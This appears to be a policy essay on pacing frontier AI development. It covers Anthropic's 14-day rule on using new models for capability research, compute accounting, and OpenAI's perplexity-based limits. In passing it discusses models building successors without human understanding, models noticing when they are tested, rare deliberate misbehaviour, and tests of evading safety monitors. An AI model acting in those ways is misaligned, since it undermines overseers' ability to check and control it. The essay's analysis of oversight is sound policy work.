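*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines five principles for AI legislation and some first steps that Anthropic would take voluntarily. Under one of these steps, for 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model in any research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Amodei calls the rule an experiment, meant to help prevent AI models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, by the mathematician Häggström (2026), quotes the rule and criticises the waiting period as far too short.

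The word "aimed" makes this a classification by goals, so a manager can apply it before a project starts. But reliability work can have several aims, and not everyone would call all of them capability improvements.

Suppose that three days after Anthropic finishes training a model, a team wants to use it to write practice tasks that teach its successor to check its work before deleting anything. If the team wants to protect customers' files, the wait doesn't seem to apply. If it wants the successor to finish longer programming jobs, the wait does apply, provided that "capabilities" includes doing a job dependably. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of capability as a performance ceiling, even the second aim might be exempt if models can already finish such jobs occasionally. The practice tasks and the resulting successor could be identical in all these cases. The sentence stating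 the rule doesn't specify which meaning of "capabilities" applies.

Other projects are easier to classify. A team that only measures how often the new model deletes files isn't trying to improve a successor. The wait applies only to the new model, so staff can keep using older models for any research.

A wrong classification matters little if it saves a project only 14 days. It would matter more under the legal waiting period that Amodei also wants, which would last perhaps 60 to 90 days and which a government agency could lengthen. In the passage that Häggström quotes, the legal version would stop companies from using a new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". This wording could refer to effects as well as aims. If it does, the rule would cover the team that wants to protect customers' files if its practice tasks also made the successor better at programming.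 An inspector could check for this afterwards by testing the successor, but the team would need an answer before it started.

### Where the computing power goes

Companies can also classify research by the computing power it uses. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. AI-driven research and development took about 12%, but that figure describes who does the work, so it doesn't help separate safety from capability.

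A safety share as small as 6% depends heavily on whether reliability work counts as safety. If training agents to make fewer serious mistakes used another 6% of the company's research computing, the safety share would be 12% with that work included and 6% without it, even though the research would be the same.

Researchers outside the companies have proposed stricter accounting. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish a breakdown of their computing, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor verify it. They count computing as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Under this definition, the tasks about deleting files would be capability work if they made the successor even slightly better at programming. Most training that makes agents more reliable would also be capability work.

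Dean and Larsen accept that many borderline cases remain. They list misclassified research among the ways a company could get around a limit, which they think could happen without deliberate deception. As a check, the company would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capability work. Projects that used more computing would be more likely to be selected, so a company couldn't easily hide a large training run among many small safety studies.

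Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that a broad definition might be best. If a limit is meant to slow AI progress, wrongly exempting a project is worse than wrongly including one. They think no rule can identify exactly which work improves capabilities. The simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but they want to leave companies room to improve safety, so they exempt some narrow safety work and narrow product development.

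They also consider it unimportant how a rule classifies work that uses very little computing. The classification of agent foundations would then hardly matter, since the field is mostly mathematics. Classification would matter more for tests of rare failures, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

The broad definition could discourage the work that Ngo wants to protect. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, a slowdown cuts capability research from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. Training against rare failures would have to share that 20% with training that makes the next model more impressive to customers, and if Ngo is right about the pressures on developers, companies would often favor the latter. The narrow exemptions avoid some of this problem, but they give companies a reason to describe ordinary reliability work as safety research.

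### Perplexity is an average

OpenAI's proposal would classify models by a measurement, so nobody would need to know what a research team intended. In an essay published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm:

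log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the text before it)

The sum runs over the N tokens of a test text, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Log-perplexity is the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise in pretraining. If a model gave that token a probability of 50% every time, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

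The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 more recently, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These figures were measured on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase, which the company kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then.

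In the terms of the first section, log-perplexity is a mean loss, with −log p as the loss on each token. It penalises very bad predictions. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in a million, the loss on that token is 13.8. Ivanov notes in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a model that could never output the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was otherwise. But the penalty depends on the probability the model gave the correct token, not on how much harm a mistake would cause.

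Rare, harmful actions can therefore have almost no effect on the average. Suppose once every million tokens, a coding model reaches a point where it might delete a customer's files. Further training cuts the chance that it does from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Deletions become a hundred times rarer, but log-perplexity on text in which the files survive falls by only about a billionth. The test also gives the model the real text before each token, so its mistakes never build up as they would over a long job.

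The average loss per token also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. A total loss of 900 on a passage averages 0.90 over 1,000 tokens but 0.75 over 1,200. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Several people at OpenAI replied that adjusting for this isn't hard.

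Pachocki's reason for relying on an average, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, is that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on compression, which he argues is equivalent to better prediction. One general measure might therefore give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

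Pachocki proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross these limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be.

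The limits would combine a capability measure that is largely an average with a safety condition about oversight. Pachocki expects current alignment auditing methods to work less well as perplexity falls, and models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them. If so, rare deliberate misbehaviour would become harder to measure as average prediction improved.

### Equal loss, different capabilities

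On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

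Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) report the figures that Kaplan used to make this point. The index is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one number:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
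| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but are 15.5 points apart. Ivanov cites Epoch's estimate that the frontier advances 16.6 points a year, so the gap equals most of a year's progress if Anthropic's version uses a similar scale. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

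OpenAI's curve supports Kaplan over a longer period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

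Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. He fitted an equation to 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, that predicts a model's index score from its log-perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved (95% interval 35% to 75%). On this estimate, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. He isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit left later training and more computing per answer as the only ways to improve them.

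Gains in reliability could also not be caught by a limit on loss, in the same way. If a company uses reinforcement learning to cut an agent's failures from 1% of steps to 0.1%, the agent can take on jobs about ten times as long, but the pretrained model's loss stays the same. Kaplan's figures don't show how much of o1's lead came from fewer failures and how much from new skills, but a limit on pretraining loss would miss both.

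According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that developers could change a model's measured perplexity by setting up training or formatting the test differently, and that a limit could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, though a developer could easily manipulate it by deliberately making its model worse on the test text. He agrees that limits on pretraining alone wouldn't be enough.

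Faisal reports that Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Because an agent that fails less often scores higher, the capability score would reflect some of the reliability that loss doesn't, but not all of it. Epoch AI uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across different settings to capture the upper end of its abilities, though Anthropic's version may differ. Two models with the same benchmark average could also get the same index score even if only one of them repeats its successes, as with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on the auditing tasks. Of Kaplan's three measures, the test of evading monitors is closest to Ngo's worst case, because it concerns what a model could do without anyone noticing.
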